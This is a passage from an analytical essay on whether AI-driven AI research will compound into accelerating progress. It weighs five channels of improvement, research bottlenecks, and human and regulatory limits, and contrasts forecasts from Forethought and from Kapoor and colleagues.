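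Speed can still matter despite this example. If a company uses the savings from cheaper training to build a more capable model with better research taste, the gain in speed leads to a gain in quality with the next model. A chemistry department that halves its costs can hire another chemist, but it can't create one who is better than anyone it could have hired before. An AI company has that option because the chips that run its experiments can also train the model that does its later research.

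The comparison can also fail if AI research increases the number of researchers without making any of them better. Cheaper inference lets a lab run more AI researchers, whereas a microscope doesn't give a lab more biologists. The chip industry's history suggests that this increase could matter a great deal where the returns to research are high.

On the other hand, some gains in quality do not break the comparison. A model may become excellent at choosing experiments on inference code but remain poor at deciding which model architecture deserves a large training run. That decision would still hold up progress. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a related limit in current agents that run complete research projects. They can make training or inference more efficient, but their own research process does not become more efficient.

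How much a gain speeds up research depends on whether it relieves the stage that currently limits research. Faster code helps if chips are scarce, more copies of an AI system help if labour is scarce, and better research taste helps if good ideas are scarce. For progress to keep accelerating, the gains also have to reach whatever stage becomes the next bottleneck.

### The five channels compared

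The table applies this reasoning to each channel. "Survives" means that a gain through the channel affects AI research much as a better instrument affects a natural science.

| Channel | Direct effect | Possible route to a better researcher | Does the comparison survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Faster coding and somewhat better research decisions | Direct, if research taste improves along with coding | Not if taste keeps improving; largely, if the gains stay within checkable tasks |
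| Better training data | A more capable model from the same training compute | Direct, if the data record research decisions and how they turned out | Not for small experiments with quick scores; unknown for larger decisions |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Less training compute for a given capability | One model later, if the company trains a more capable model | Not if the company does this; largely, if it only runs more experiments |
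| Cheaper inference | More AI researchers, or more reasoning by each one | Longer reasoning, or savings that pay for training | Partly, because an instrument can't add researchers, but repeated work and scarce chips limit the gain |
| Infrastructure code | More work from the same chips and fewer failed runs | Only through savings that pay for training | Mostly, because the hardware limits how often the company can make such savings |

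The row on more capable models is the most important and the most uncertain. Anthropic's staff seem to have used AI mainly to run more experiments, and they now have more ideas than they can pursue, like the scientists with growing backlogs. So bottlenecks shift in AI research as they do in the natural sciences.

They may not last as long, though. A team can often test an idea on a small model within hours, while a biologist may wait months for an animal study. Hall quotes the Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou, who says that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Quick tests also produce the records of successes and failures that a model could learn better taste from. A biology laboratory could keep such records too, but it would collect them slowly and need someone else to train the model.

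### People, organisations and compounding

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators could work differently.

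Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this position in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI with electricity and the internet. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* similarly concludes that if reasoning becomes abundant, the harder limits on science will be choosing what to pursue, getting physical evidence, validating results, and having institutions that people trust to decide.

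This argument is strong for medicine but weaker for AI research, because a company can use a new training method without a clinical trial, and its staff can work with a new model before the public sees it. But people and organisations can still slow the feedback. Slow adoption by customers would reduce the revenue that pays for chips, and safety testing can delay a model's use even inside the company. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment, even if AI met the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration.

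Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones, and most evaluations of recursive self-improvement use the first kind. In the researchers' first tests, frontier agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The result may understate how useful the agents are to an AI company, which needs changes that improve its models rather than publishable papers. But reviewers look for many of the same things a research lead would, such as a worthwhile question and a conclusion that follows from the evidence.

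*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a similar concern. It describes weak improvement loops, with people still involved, as already at work, but says that self-improvement may fizzle out if methods of feedback and evaluation can't keep up. It suggests looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would use early data to predict when the gains will level off. These would be very useful, but early data could mislead, as they would during the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

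Those who expect compounding can cite human population growth as a much older example. Forethought notes that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm, so each doubling took less time than the last even though it added twice as many people. Population growth has since slowed, and Forethought expects any acceleration in AI to end eventually too, for example as it approaches physical limits.

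Forethought estimates a 50% chance of acceleration from software alone. Because the loops add together, its estimate rises to about 75% with AI-designed chips and about 90% with robot-built chip factories. But the additional loops depend on physical work, where AI developers face the same kind of delay as chemists. *From AGI to ASI* also expects such steps to dampen self-improvement.

The two sides disagree less than these forecasts suggest. Forethought's probabilities apply after AI has fully automated the work of improving AI, and they leave out regulation and other human limits. Kapoor and colleagues are mostly concerned with those limits, and with whether AI can do open-ended research at all. They plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. If expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, the full automation that Forethought assumes will look much more realistic. If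 reviewers keep rejecting them while scores on checkable tasks rise, AI research will look more like the other sciences, with a backlog of quickly produced work that people still have to judge.
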